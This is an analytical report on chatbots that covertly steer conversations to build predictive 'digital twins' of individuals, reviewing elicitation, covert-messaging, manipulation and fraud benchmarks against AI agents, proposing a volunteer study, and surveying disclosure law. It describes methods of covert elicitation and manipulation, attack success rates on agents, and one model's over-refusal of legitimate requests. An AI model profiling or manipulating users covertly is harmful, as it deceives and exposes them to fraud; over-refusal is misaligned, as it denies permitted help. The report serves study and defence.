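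Even the 1.6 points aren't all due to the conversations with her. If a model of finance managers in general had an *r* of 0.15, it would gain him 1.2 points, and weeks of steering would have added the other 0.4.

The last condition is the least studied. People don't always make the same choice twice, and a twin can't account for a fraud warning the manager has just read. A rehearsal of the first message also doesn't cover what happens if she replies with a question or calls the supplier.

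### The nearest thing to a test

No published study seems to have used a model of a specific person to choose a message, sent that person the message, and compared the result with that of a message chosen without the model.

The reply-picking software in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments comes closest to testing replies on a model of a specific person, though its model was of people in general. Before each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in people's opinions, scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring reply. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points with open models but by only 0.6 with commercial models, possibly because the commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

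In a random half of the conversations, the scoring model also had the person's demographics, politics, initial opinion and reasons for it. This added less than 1 point, as did the other methods of personalisation. It is the best available evidence on what personal data add to rehearsal, and it suggests they add little, at least for political opinions.

The scoring model had an advantage the stranger's twin would lack, because it was trained on records of how real people's opinions had changed. A company that runs a popular chatbot could collect such data by trying different messages on its users. The stranger has one target and perhaps one attempt, so he has more reason to rehearse, but he can't find out whether the twin is right until he sends the request.

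## Tests that could measure the whole capability

Researchers can check a twin more safely than the stranger can, because they can ask volunteers to make the choices the twin is supposed to predict. But so far, most benchmarks test only one step of the process, and most of those use a computer program in place of the person.

### Learning what someone hasn't said

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tested whether language models can discover a user's preferences by asking about them. In one example, GPT-4o played a user who wanted restaurant recommendations for Mumbai and would mention avoiding spicy food only in reply to a relevant question. The model under test could ask up to ten questions. After each reply, it wrote a full recommendation, and GPT-4o also judged whether the recommendation satisfied all of the user's hidden preferences.

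Across this task, a summarising task and 20 Questions, success ranged from 32% to 98%. When the user had three hidden preferences, models satisfied all of them about 90% of the time for medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time for shopping. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

The scoring was generous, because the test ended at the first satisfactory recommendation and a model had up to ten attempts. But nobody will tell the stranger when his picture of the manager is correct. The scores also don't separate learning a preference from using it. The most common errors were forgetting a preference the model had already discovered, or applying it only partly.

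*τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) used newer models and varied when the user revealed each requirement. The user wants a book that is, for example, science fiction, for young adults and published no later than 2001. A program with fixed rules plays the user and answers the model's questions. The table shows how often the model recommended a suitable book.

| The user's requirements | Average of four models | GPT-6.1 Sol | Simple script |
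|---|---|---|---|
| All stated at the start | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Most stated only when asked | 76% | 44% | 100% |
| At least one never stated | 28% | 15% | 96% |

In the second row, the models often failed because they didn't ask. GPT-6.1 Sol learned none of the available facts in 40% to 49% of these conversations. With an added instruction to ask about unstated requirements, every model succeeded at least 93% of the time.

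In the third row, the user declines to discuss at least one requirement and only accepts or rejects the books the model proposes. The script, which contains no language model, treated each refusal as a sign of a hidden requirement. It listed the possible requirements and used each rejected book to rule some out. The language models usually recommended a book without proposing it first. Once the researchers explained what refusals and rejections meant, the models succeeded 71% to 83% of the time.

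A refusal can therefore help a questioner. But in this benchmark a refusal always meant the user had a requirement, whereas the manager might refuse to discuss payments out of habit or because of company policy.

Each preference in the two benchmarks can be stated in a sentence, and the model only has to find and apply it. But a twin also has to predict choices that never came up in the conversation.

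### Hiding a purpose and guarding a secret

A covert questioner also has to write messages that serve its purpose without revealing it. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests something similar with a word game. The model sees about a dozen related words, one of which is secret, and writes a message of up to five words. An ally who knows the secret has to pick this message out from decoys. An opponent who doesn't know the secret tries to guess it from the message. If the secret is "hat", "rabbit" works well because the ally can connect it to a magician's hat, but it doesn't point the opponent clearly to "hat".

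The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards messages that the ally recognises and the opponent can't decode. Humans averaged 59, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22, GPT-5.4 scored 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10. A message that only gave a synonym for the category, and so contained nothing about the secret, scored 28. The models' most common mistake was writing messages that were too obvious.

Newer models may be better at this. The comparison with steering is also inexact, because a chatbot can pursue its purpose gradually over weeks of messages, and the manager isn't trying to pick that purpose from a list of 12.

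*Say Something Else* covers the defender's side. In 792 invented scenarios, a language model replied to messages on behalf of a user with something to keep private, such as a job interview the user didn't want a supervisor to know about. Another model played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions, without being told to probe. A third model then tried to guess the private facts. The table shows how much the follow-ups increased the third model's share of exact guesses.

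| How the model protected the fact | Increase in exact guesses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gave a true but vague answer | 11.8 |
| Left the fact out | 8.3 |
| No protection | 6.2 |
| Gave a plausible false answer | 3.9 |

The largest increase for any model was 17.7 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro's vague answers (the abstract gives 16.3). Vague answers narrowed down the possibilities and led to more questions, which the models tended to answer with something closer to the truth.

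This suggests that even a questioner with no hidden goal can learn a lot by following up. But the respondent that gave way was a language model, and a person who has decided to be vague may be more stubborn. The last row shows that a plausible false answer held up best under questioning, so a questioner may have trouble telling which parts of a transcript to leave out of a twin.

### Benchmarks that attack AI agents

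Two benchmarks from late 2026 use realistic frauds, but their targets are AI agents that handle money and messages for a user. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 played the fraudster in 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. On the Chinese tasks, it obtained money or sensitive information from GPT-6 in 16.9% of attempts and from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 84.3%. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added forged images, documents and websites. Its attack success rates ranged from 7.1% against Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 also refused 32.1% of legitimate requests, so part of its resistance may have come from refusing too much.

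These rates matter to the manager if she lets an agent pay her invoices, but they don't show how often the same frauds would work on her. In *SEA*, adding a safety instruction cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, whereas a third of the people in Figueiredo and colleagues' phone trial still gave up secrets after the strongest warning.

*SEA* does not isolate what personal data add to an attack, although its fraudsters know more about the user at higher difficulty levels. At the level where they gain rich personal details, the agent also loses its means of checking their story, so any rise in success could come from either change. A version that varied only the fraudster's knowledge would fill a gap in the evidence on persuasion, at least for agents.

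### When a language model plays the person

Tests on simulated targets are cheap and harm nobody, but the simulations don't behave much like people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers, served by the same AI agent. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. The models tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely got annoyed. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

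More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues told one model about these differences and asked it to act more like a person, some features improved but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *AutoSim* (2026), the simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that none of 24 simulators came close to the variety of real users in coding and writing tasks.

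An unrealistic simulator can make steering look more or less useful than it is. A simulated manager who volunteers everything would tell an ordinary chatbot as much as one that steers, so steering would look useless. A simulated manager who answers only direct questions, like the user in Tsaknakis and colleagues' benchmark, would tell an ordinary chatbot almost nothing, so steering would look essential. Real people fall in between. In 11,348 human conversations about films, Narasimhan and Narasimhan found that people stated 36% of their first requirements unprompted, 52% in answer to a question and 12% only after seeing a suggestion.

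The choice of user simulator can change scores as much as the choice of model. When language models replaced the rule-following user in Narasimhan and Narasimhan's benchmark, one agent's success fell by 7 to 10 points, mostly because the new simulated users didn't reveal everything they should have when asked.

The hidden facts can be unrealistic too. GPT-5.4 wrote the hidden facts in *Say Something Else*. If a model invents a 50-year-old finance manager, it may well make her cautious about new suppliers, and another model could guess this from her job and age without asking anything. Suchecki and Florès found that language models exaggerate this kind of link between a person's profile and their attitudes. A simple check is to have the questioner guess the hidden facts before the conversation and count only what it learns beyond those guesses.

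Simulated people also tend to want the same thing throughout a conversation. *AcCoRD* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks fix a user's preferences before it starts, so a questioner never has to deal with someone who changes her mind.

Checking whether a simulated person is consistent doesn't solve these problems. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, had language models imitate 75 public figures and fictional characters. The imitations' choices in invented situations correlated at 0.80 with their descriptions of their own personalities, but only at 0.57 with how members of the public had rated the real figure or character. Ordinary chatbot users have no outside ratings to compare with. A twin of the manager could therefore be consistent and still not resemble the manager.

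### An end-to-end test with volunteers

A test of the whole chain needs people. The nearest existing design is Deng and colleagues' comparison of interviews about windows, which had no ordinary-chat group and no hidden purpose. A fuller version could work like this:

1. **Record choices first.** Volunteers answer questions and make decisions with small sums at stake, such as which mock invoices to pay when correct decisions earn them money. Nobody who builds the twins can see these answers.
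2. **Randomise the conversations.** Each volunteer uses a chatbot for a task they actually want help with. One group has an ordinary chat, another also answers fixed questions on the relevant subjects, and a third has a steered chat. The language model and the number of messages are the same for everyone.
3. **Build the twins.** The researchers turn each transcript into a twin by a procedure that they fixed in advance. They also build a demographics-only twin of every volunteer and save all the predictions.
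4. **Score the predictions later.** A few weeks afterwards, the volunteers face the same questions and decisions again, and the researchers compare these new choices with the predictions.

Recording volunteers' choices before the conversation makes it possible to measure their test-retest consistency and check whether the conversation changed them. If choices shift more in the steered group than in the others, the chatbot has influenced people as well as learned about them, and a twin might do well by predicting that influence.

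The main result is the share of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency that the conversation closes:

share of gap closed = (*A* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*)

*A* is the accuracy of the twins from the steered chats, *B* is the accuracy of the demographics-only baseline, and *R* is the test-retest consistency. Suppose *B* is 0.70, *A* is 0.73 and *R* is 0.82. Then the steered chats close 0.03 of a gap of 0.12, or 0.25. (The normalised accuracy would be 0.89.)

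The same calculation works for the other groups. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.70 | 0 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Fixed questions | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Steered chat | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| The volunteer's own earlier choices | 0.82 | 1 |

Here, ordinary conversation would have achieved a third of what the steered chats achieve, and steering beats a plain list of questions by only 0.08.

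The share can also be negative. Park and colleagues measured error instead of accuracy in their money games, but the same calculation on their rounded figures gives (0.27 − 0.29) / (0.27 − 0.21), or about −0.33. A twin that predicts better than people's own earlier choices would score above 1.

Such a test would have to be large. If twins' accuracy varies between volunteers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Detecting the 1-point difference between steered chat and fixed questions in the table would take about 1,570 per group. Even with 175 people in the steered group, the 0.25 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.37, assuming the other two numbers are exact. Comparing each twin with the demographics-only twin of the same volunteer should reduce the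 noise, since some people are easier to predict than others whatever data the twin is built from.

Twins could be accurate without telling people apart, so the researchers should also report how well predicted and actual answers correlate across people for each question. They could also score each twin's predictions against the answers of a different volunteer in the same group. If accuracy hardly falls, the twins have modeled people in general rather than the individual volunteers.

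### What to add to the basic test

Several additions would connect the test to the actors who might use this capability.

**Existing data.** Some volunteers could donate their chat histories, emails or purchase records. The researchers would build one twin from the records alone and another from the records plus the steered chat. Comparing the twins' accuracy would measure how much steering adds for the manager's employer or a company that already has her data.

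**False answers.** Researchers could tell a random half of the volunteers beforehand that they may make up anything they would rather not share. After the study, volunteers in both halves would mark the false statements in their transcripts. Rebuilding each twin without those statements would show how much they had worsened it. The marks would also show whether people lie about opinions and past decisions as often as about their names and ages, which Zhan and colleagues couldn't check.

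**Noticing.** Before revealing the purpose, the researchers could ask volunteers what they thought the chatbot was trying to do, starting with an open question to avoid suggesting the answer. They would need to compare the answers with those of the ordinary-chat group, because some people suspect every chatbot. If 30% of the steered group and 20% of the ordinary group report suspicion, steering accounts for only 10 percentage points. Recording when people leave would also help estimate the chance that a pointed question ends the conversation, which is another unknown in the covert questioner's problem.

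A last stage could test whether a twin can help influence its volunteer as well as predict them. The researchers could use each twin to choose which of several harmless messages to send its volunteer, such as reminders to back up a computer. For a control group, they would choose the messages with a model of people in general. They would then compare how many people in each group act on the message. To test whether a twin sounds like its volunteer, people who know the volunteer could try to tell the two apart.

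### What a model can do and what it does unasked

In this test, researchers would instruct the AI system to steer the chat, so the test would measure whether it can gather the data, not whether it tends to do so without instructions. Ability and tendency can differ, as with GPT-6.1 Sol, which could find out what book people wanted but often didn't ask.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides for manipulation. The nine experiments at Google DeepMind had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one option. Others read cards that favoured one option.

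In one condition, the model had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative tactics in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, but the two conditions didn't differ significantly in how many people changed their views on policy or agreed to sign a petition. Counting tactics was therefore a poor way to predict influence, and counting personal questions could be an equally poor way to predict how good a twin will be.

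The researchers gave the model the hidden goal, so the 8.8% still doesn't measure what the model does entirely unasked. The model also used manipulative tactics more often when simulated participants replaced the real ones, so a test of tendencies needs real people too.

Models may also agree to help a person who wants to do this. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) used scripted conversations in which a user gradually asks for help manipulating someone close to them. Eight models, most of them small and open, gave harmful help in 79% of these conversations on average, and in 53% after a general safety instruction. A filter that tracked risk across the whole conversation reduced the rate to zero, but it was given the identity of the manipulators in advance, which a real filter would have to infer. Refusals are unlikely to be much of an obstacle for the stranger, who can choose a small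 open model and leave out the filter.

No published study seems to have tested whether an AI system seeks data for a model of someone without being asked. The indirect evidence is mixed. The benign chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial rarely asked personal questions. The steering in *Bowling with ChatGPT* and the notes that ChatGPT saves unasked are weak evidence of such behavior, because the purpose of the steering is unknown and OpenAI designed the note-saving feature.

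A direct test would have to separate surplus questions from useful ones, since a budgeting assistant has good reasons to ask about income. Researchers could give the chatbot everything it needs at the start, so that any further personal question is surplus. They could vary whether the chatbot has somewhere to store notes and whether it has a goal that knowing about the user would help it achieve, such as selling a subscription. If it asks more surplus questions when it has both, that would be a warning sign even if no single question looks suspicious. An easy first step would be to count surplus questions in the conversations that Narasimhan and Narasimhan have released, where a third of the tasks begin with every requirement stated.

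### What developers test for

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes what the company calls an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and are likely to cause severe large-scale harm as a result. Akbulut and colleagues' paper explains the methods behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, so Google DeepMind tests this ability on people.

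Its framework has no threshold for drawing out personal data or modelling individuals. A model that was excellent at learning how the manager decides about payments, but no better than others at changing her mind, wouldn't reach the manipulation threshold. A single fraud against her would also fall far below the scale of harm the framework addresses. These limits are reasonable for a document about catastrophes, but they mean that passing this assessment isn't evidence that a model lacks the capability.

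Akbulut and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also mention manipulation or related ideas in their model cards or similar documents. These mentions don't show that the companies run tests with people, or that they test elicitation or the modelling of individuals at all.

Much of the end-to-end test would fit into evaluations like Google DeepMind's, which already recruit thousands of people, hide the model's goal from them and measure their choices. The main additions would be a second session for the held-out choices and a digital twin of each participant.

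### Consent, deletion and publication

Those additions also create the main ethical problem. The test can't show whether people notice a chatbot collecting data for a model of them if the volunteers already know it is doing so. But keeping this from them would mean building a model of someone without their knowledge, which is what the test is meant to study.

One compromise is to tell all volunteers at the start that some of the study's chatbots may try to learn about them, and that the researchers may build a model from what they say. The researchers would not tell them which chatbots or which subjects. The groups would remain comparable because everyone would get the same warning. People would probably be more suspicious than in ordinary life, so the results would tend to understate what steering can do.

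Researchers could ask each volunteer for consent again after a debriefing in which they explain what the chatbot was doing and show the volunteer the transcript. They would build the twin only if the volunteer still agrees. People who revealed the most may be the most likely to refuse, which would make steering look weaker than it was. Reporting how many people withdraw from each group would at least expose the problem.

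Participants need a thorough debriefing, not just a paragraph at the end of a survey. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, participants heard about invented charities, funds and supplements. Afterwards they watched a video and read an explanation, then had to pass a quiz on it. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. In a study that builds models of specific people, participants should also see some of the predictions about them, if they want to, and learn how often such predictions are wrong.

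Volunteers can't consent for anyone else. The manager's transcript might describe a colleague's mistakes or a relative's illness, and the researchers should remove such details before they build anything.

A twin that consists of a language model and a transcript in the prompt is easy to delete. The researchers only have to delete the transcript and its copies, including any held by the company that runs the model. If they fine-tuned a model on one person, they have to delete that model as well. If they trained a shared model on many volunteers' data, they can't simply remove one person's contribution afterwards, so a study that promises deletion should avoid shared training. It should also limit each twin to the questions that the volunteer agreed to, because a twin can answer questions that the person would have refused.

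Publishing more detail makes a result easier to check but also easier to misuse. The design, the scoring code and the average results for each group are useful to everyone. The steering instructions, the most productive sequences of questions, the transcripts and the twins themselves would mostly help someone in the stranger's position. *SEA* prints its attacker's instructions in an appendix, with evidence that they work on software. Publishing the instructions from a trial with volunteers would be riskier, because they would come with evidence that they work on people. One option is to have an outside team rerun the analysis under supervision, which would allow independent checks without releasing the method.

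## What people notice, and what disclosure and consent rules require

Volunteers in a test like this would know that some of the chatbots were trying to learn about them, but the finance manager doesn't know that about hers. Somebody could give her notice by telling her that she is talking to an AI, that it is collecting data, or that a model of her exists. But notice helps only if she can act on it, and the stranger has a strong reason not to give it.

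### What people think their words give away

Even without a notice, the manager might protect herself by watching what she types. To test how well people can do this, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 US adults short comments and asked how likely a language model was to work out each of eight facts about the writer, such as age, location and income. Each comment revealed one of the eight, though participants didn't know that. They did only slightly better than chance, although more than 40% had a professional degree or a doctorate.

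One of the study's scores gives half its credit for spotting the fact that a comment reveals and half for ruling out the other seven, so being suspicious of everything wouldn't have helped. Someone who thinks a model can infer everything scores 0.5, the same as someone who thinks it can infer nothing.

The researchers then told participants which fact the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it to hide that fact while keeping the meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. Participants did better than Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from text, but worse than ChatGPT. They mostly paraphrased, which was the least effective method. Making a detail more general or ambiguous worked better. For example, changing "the tram" to "the streetcar" still suggests a city that has one, but changing it to "my commute" doesn't.

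The manager's task is harder because nobody tells her what to hide, and a single message she misses can reveal a fact. If three of her messages reveal the same fact and she has an independent 28% chance of fixing each, she fixes all three only about 2% of the time.

However, the comments were synthetic, and the facts were mostly demographic. People might be better or worse at judging what their own messages reveal about how they make decisions.

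People guard some kinds of data. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users for *From Awareness to Practice*. They were very cautious about credit card, social security and phone numbers but more willing to share preferences and details of their relationships. For *'AI is from the devil.'*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people, including some who didn't use chatbots. Those who did said they rarely shared identifiers or passwords but often shared opinions and facts about their health and lifestyle.

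This is a sensible way to avoid identity theft, but it protects very little of the data needed to build a digital twin. The stranger can learn how the manager judges suppliers without seeing her card number.

### When people see what a system has inferred

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a person's ChatGPT history and infers things the person never stated. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave and mentions that she can still send some client work that night. The tool infers with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while ill, and shows her the messages behind this inference.

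Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 such inferences about themselves. They were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, and others were right but were things the person didn't want the system to know.

Participants also cared about who would use the inferences. Even those who worried a lot about privacy were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so.

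The eighteen people who agreed to give researchers their chat histories are probably more relaxed about this than most. But the tool favoured inferences it rated as sensitive, which should have made the participants more uncomfortable.

Their curiosity matters because showing people the inferences made about them could help whoever is building the model. Suppose the manager sees a note that she hesitates over payments to new suppliers, and corrects it to say that she hesitates only when the bank account is abroad. Her correction makes the model more accurate. She may want that if an honest company is building it, but the stranger could show her the same page to collect better data.

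### Labels, denials and warnings

Labeling a chatbot as an AI probably won't stop people from revealing things to it. Participants in Zhan and colleagues' trial and in Peters and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to software, and the chatbots that tried to draw out information still got it. Zhan's participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones.

The label might even encourage disclosure. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer health questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer reported less fear of revealing things than those who believed a person did, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The likely reason is that people don't expect a machine to judge them, which may also be true of current chatbots, though the interviewer was much more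 limited.

Some chatbots also contradict the label. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes the replies seven chatbots on five companion platforms gave when asked in early November 2026 whether they were human. Five more or less said yes, including one on Nastia that called itself "fully flesh and blood". Some were playing characters, such as Oscar Wilde, so few users would have taken their answers literally. These are a few examples rather than a survey, and they don't show what labels were elsewhere on the screen.

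A warning about what the other side wants seems more promising than an AI label. In Figueiredo and colleagues' phone trial, the strongest warning cut disclosure by more than half. Participants who received it had just learned how phone fraud works, whereas the manager can't learn from an AI label why her chatbot keeps asking about suppliers. Neither Lucas's experiment nor the phone trial tested a notice that a chatbot is gathering data to model the person.

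It is also unclear how long a warning would keep working over weeks of use. Respondents to Gumusel and colleagues' survey seldom read privacy policies, so few of them would see a notice placed in one.

### Five things a notice could say

A notice could give the manager five different pieces of information, which would affect different links in the chain.

| What she learns | What this could interrupt |
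|---|---|
| She is talking to an AI | Her failure to notice that it is one |
| What data it collects, and why | Her willingness to reveal the data |
| What it has inferred about her | The accuracy of the model |
| A model of her exists | The model's usefulness against her |
| Who may use the model | The same, if she can refuse particular users |

The AI label may help her colleague more than it helps her. If a model writes to the colleague in her name, a label on that message immediately shows that an AI wrote it.

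The second notice works only if it gives the real purpose. The manager probably assumes that a chatbot stores her messages. But if she learned that it records how she judges suppliers in order to predict which payments she will approve, she could leave, change the subject or give false answers. The notice also has to come early, because she can't take back what she has already told the stranger.

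Telling a person what the system has inferred about her could make its model of her less accurate if she can delete the inferences and stop the system from making them again. If she can only correct them, telling her might make the model more accurate.

Learning that a model of her exists can help her even after the conversations are over. She could ask her colleagues to call her to confirm any unusual request that appears to come from her, and she could be more careful with requests that suit her habits. The second defence is weak, though, because a message tested on the model doesn't have to look personal, and the version that works best may be a short, ordinary invoice.

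A list of who may use the model can go out of date. Phillips reports that Character.ai, a companion chatbot company with a vast collection of users' conversations, filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026, and warns that this data may be sold or licensed. A sign-up notice could not have named a buyer who appeared years later. The company could have promised to ask users again before any transfer, but that promise would protect them only if it remained binding in bankruptcy.

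### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers several of these notices. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences, reliability or behaviour. A digital twin of the manager fits this definition.

Under Article 13, anyone who collects data from her must tell her at the time who they are, what the data are for, and who will receive them, or at least what kinds of recipients. Regulators' guidelines treat purposes such as developing new services as too vague. So if the stranger operated in the EU, he would already be breaking the law by presenting his chatbot as a budgeting tool while using it to study her approvals.

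Article 15 lets her request a copy of the data held about her, which generally includes inferences. But she first has to suspect that somebody holds such data, and then find out who.

The GDPR is weaker on the fourth notice. Its preamble says people should be told about profiling and its consequences, but it isn't binding by itself. The binding duty to explain how a system works mainly covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Testing a sales message on someone's twin probably isn't such a decision.

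The GDPR doesn't always require consent for profiling. A company can rely on its "legitimate interests" when the person's interests and rights don't outweigh them. The person can object, and if the profiling is for direct marketing, the company must then stop. Explicit consent is one of the few grounds for using sensitive data, such as facts about health, religion or political opinions. Weeks of open conversation will probably include some of these.

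Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The manager knows that her budgeting tool is a chatbot, so the stranger could satisfy this rule without changing anything.

Article 50 also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, audio or video. If the stranger imitated the manager, this rule would cover a phone call in her cloned voice but not an email in her written style.

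The Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, is more relevant. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort someone's behaviour, when this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Steering the manager towards a fraudulent payment could meet all these conditions, but steering her to reveal which adverts she likes might not, because the harm is small and hard to prove. The ban therefore covers some uses of a model but not data collection as such.

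### American and Danish laws

Gumusel and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on either AI or data privacy, so the rules depend on the state. New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. California requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think a companion chatbot was human. It also lets users harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

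California's law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. That exclusion could apply to the stranger's budgeting tool, even though the tool builds a record of the manager over weeks. The notice that the law requires for companion chatbots isn't about profiling either.

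Likeness laws cover the finished imitation, not the conversations used to gather data for it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives people a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, including simulations of their voice. It wouldn't stop someone from building a text model of the manager's opinions and keeping it private.

In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, a briefing for the British bill discussed below, Onwurah says that Denmark has given citizens full ownership of their face, voice and body. The Danish government's 2025 draft was narrower. It would let people object when someone makes a realistic digital imitation of them available to the public without consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. If the final law follows the draft, it might not cover a voice clone that makes one phone call to one supplier, because the call doesn't make the imitation available to the public,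 and it certainly wouldn't cover a twin used only for rehearsal.

The table compares the laws that involve notice with the British bill.

| Information | GDPR | AI Act | New York and California companion laws | British bill, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is an AI | No | Yes, unless obvious | Yes (in California, if people might be misled) | No |
| What is collected, and why | Yes | No | No | Yes, as part of consent |
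| What was inferred | On request | No | No | Unclear |
| A model of you exists | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Who may use it | Yes, sometimes only by category | No | No | Probably |

### The British bill on digital twins

Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, proposed a bill in September 2026 to regulate the model itself. According to her briefing, the bill would ban anyone from creating a digital twin of a person without that person's explicit consent. Onwurah (2026), in *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill*, calls this practice "stealth-twinning" and argues that companies use such models to predict people's behaviour, target adverts and sometimes encourage extreme behaviour.

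The consent would have to meet the standard that British data protection law already sets for sensitive data. It would have to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a line in a privacy policy wouldn't be enough. Children under 13 couldn't consent, and the briefing leaves open whether a parent could consent for them. Exemptions would cover purposes such as educational research, as well as models of people who have died.

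This goes further than the GDPR because a company couldn't rely on its legitimate interests and wait for people to object. It also goes further than a right to reset algorithms, which Onwurah's committee had called for in 2025 without success, because it requires consent before anyone builds a model instead of deleting the model afterwards.

Wang and colleagues' results are a problem for any rule of this kind. If people can barely guess what their words reveal, they may agree to a model without understanding what it will contain. But Monteiro and colleagues' participants had clear preferences about who should use the inferences. People may therefore be better able to decide about each use separately, such as personalising the chatbot, choosing adverts or giving an outside company access. Separate consent would also mean more consent screens, which people may click through.

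The bill is very unlikely to become law. Onwurah introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026) gives 9 September as the date of the decision on whether to let her introduce it. *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* (Howse, 2026) reported the same day that the bill would probably fail without government support.

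The bill's next stage, a second reading, was due on 13 November, according to UK Parliament's record of the bill. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists other MPs' bills on housing, cancer, coastal communities and gambling first for that day. Such bills rarely progress unless they are high on the list or nobody objects, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business. So this one has probably stalled, and even a successful second reading would have left it several stages from becoming law.

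The UK government could still act on the subject another way. It issued a call for evidence on data regulation and AI, which Privacy International answered in September 2026 with *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

### Three definitions and three hard cases

The bill's scope is described in three ways, so its supporters and opponents could easily disagree about what it would ban. In a press release, Onwurah promises a definition that covers any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. The provisional definition in Onwurah's briefing is narrower, covering an electronic representation of a person that is created to simulate human appearance or "cognitive performance" and has characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences. The official long title, in UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026),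 refers to software that uses or holds personal data "for the purpose of modelling the preferences or behaviours of a person".

The long title states a bill's scope and isn't a definition, but the clauses are supposed to stay within that scope. The table shows how each wording applies to three products that are less sinister than the stranger's chatbot.

| Product | Press release | Provisional definition | Long title |
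|---|---|---|---|
| Sales profile | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered if software uses it to predict behaviour |
| Ghostwriting tool | Covered if it includes preferences | Covered | Probably covered |
| Parody chatbot | Covered if it includes preferences | Covered | Probably covered |

A supplier's sales profile of the manager records that she buys in March and dislikes long contracts, and gives her a 60% chance of renewing. Nobody would mistake this for her, and it doesn't simulate her thinking in any ordinary sense. But it does include her preferences, so under the press release's wording the supplier would have to ask for her explicit consent. So would a shop that recommends products or a streaming service that suggests films. Onwurah may well intend this, since the press release mentions purchases and streaming preferences, but a law about digital twins would then cover most personalisation.

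The manager trains a ghostwriting tool on her sent emails so that it can draft new ones in her style. The provisional definition covers this tool because it simulates how she writes. Consent is easy while the tool is hers. It is harder if she leaves and her employer keeps using the tool to write without her, because she agreed to a tool that helps her write. Her consent would have to distinguish between these uses.

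Suppose a comedian builds a chatbot that parodies a government minister by imitating the minister's speeches and opinions. It has speech, personality and values, so it meets the provisional definition, and the minister could block it by refusing consent. Other targets of satire could do the same unless the bill exempts parody. The exemptions in the briefing are only examples, so the bill could add one for parody, as the Danish draft did.

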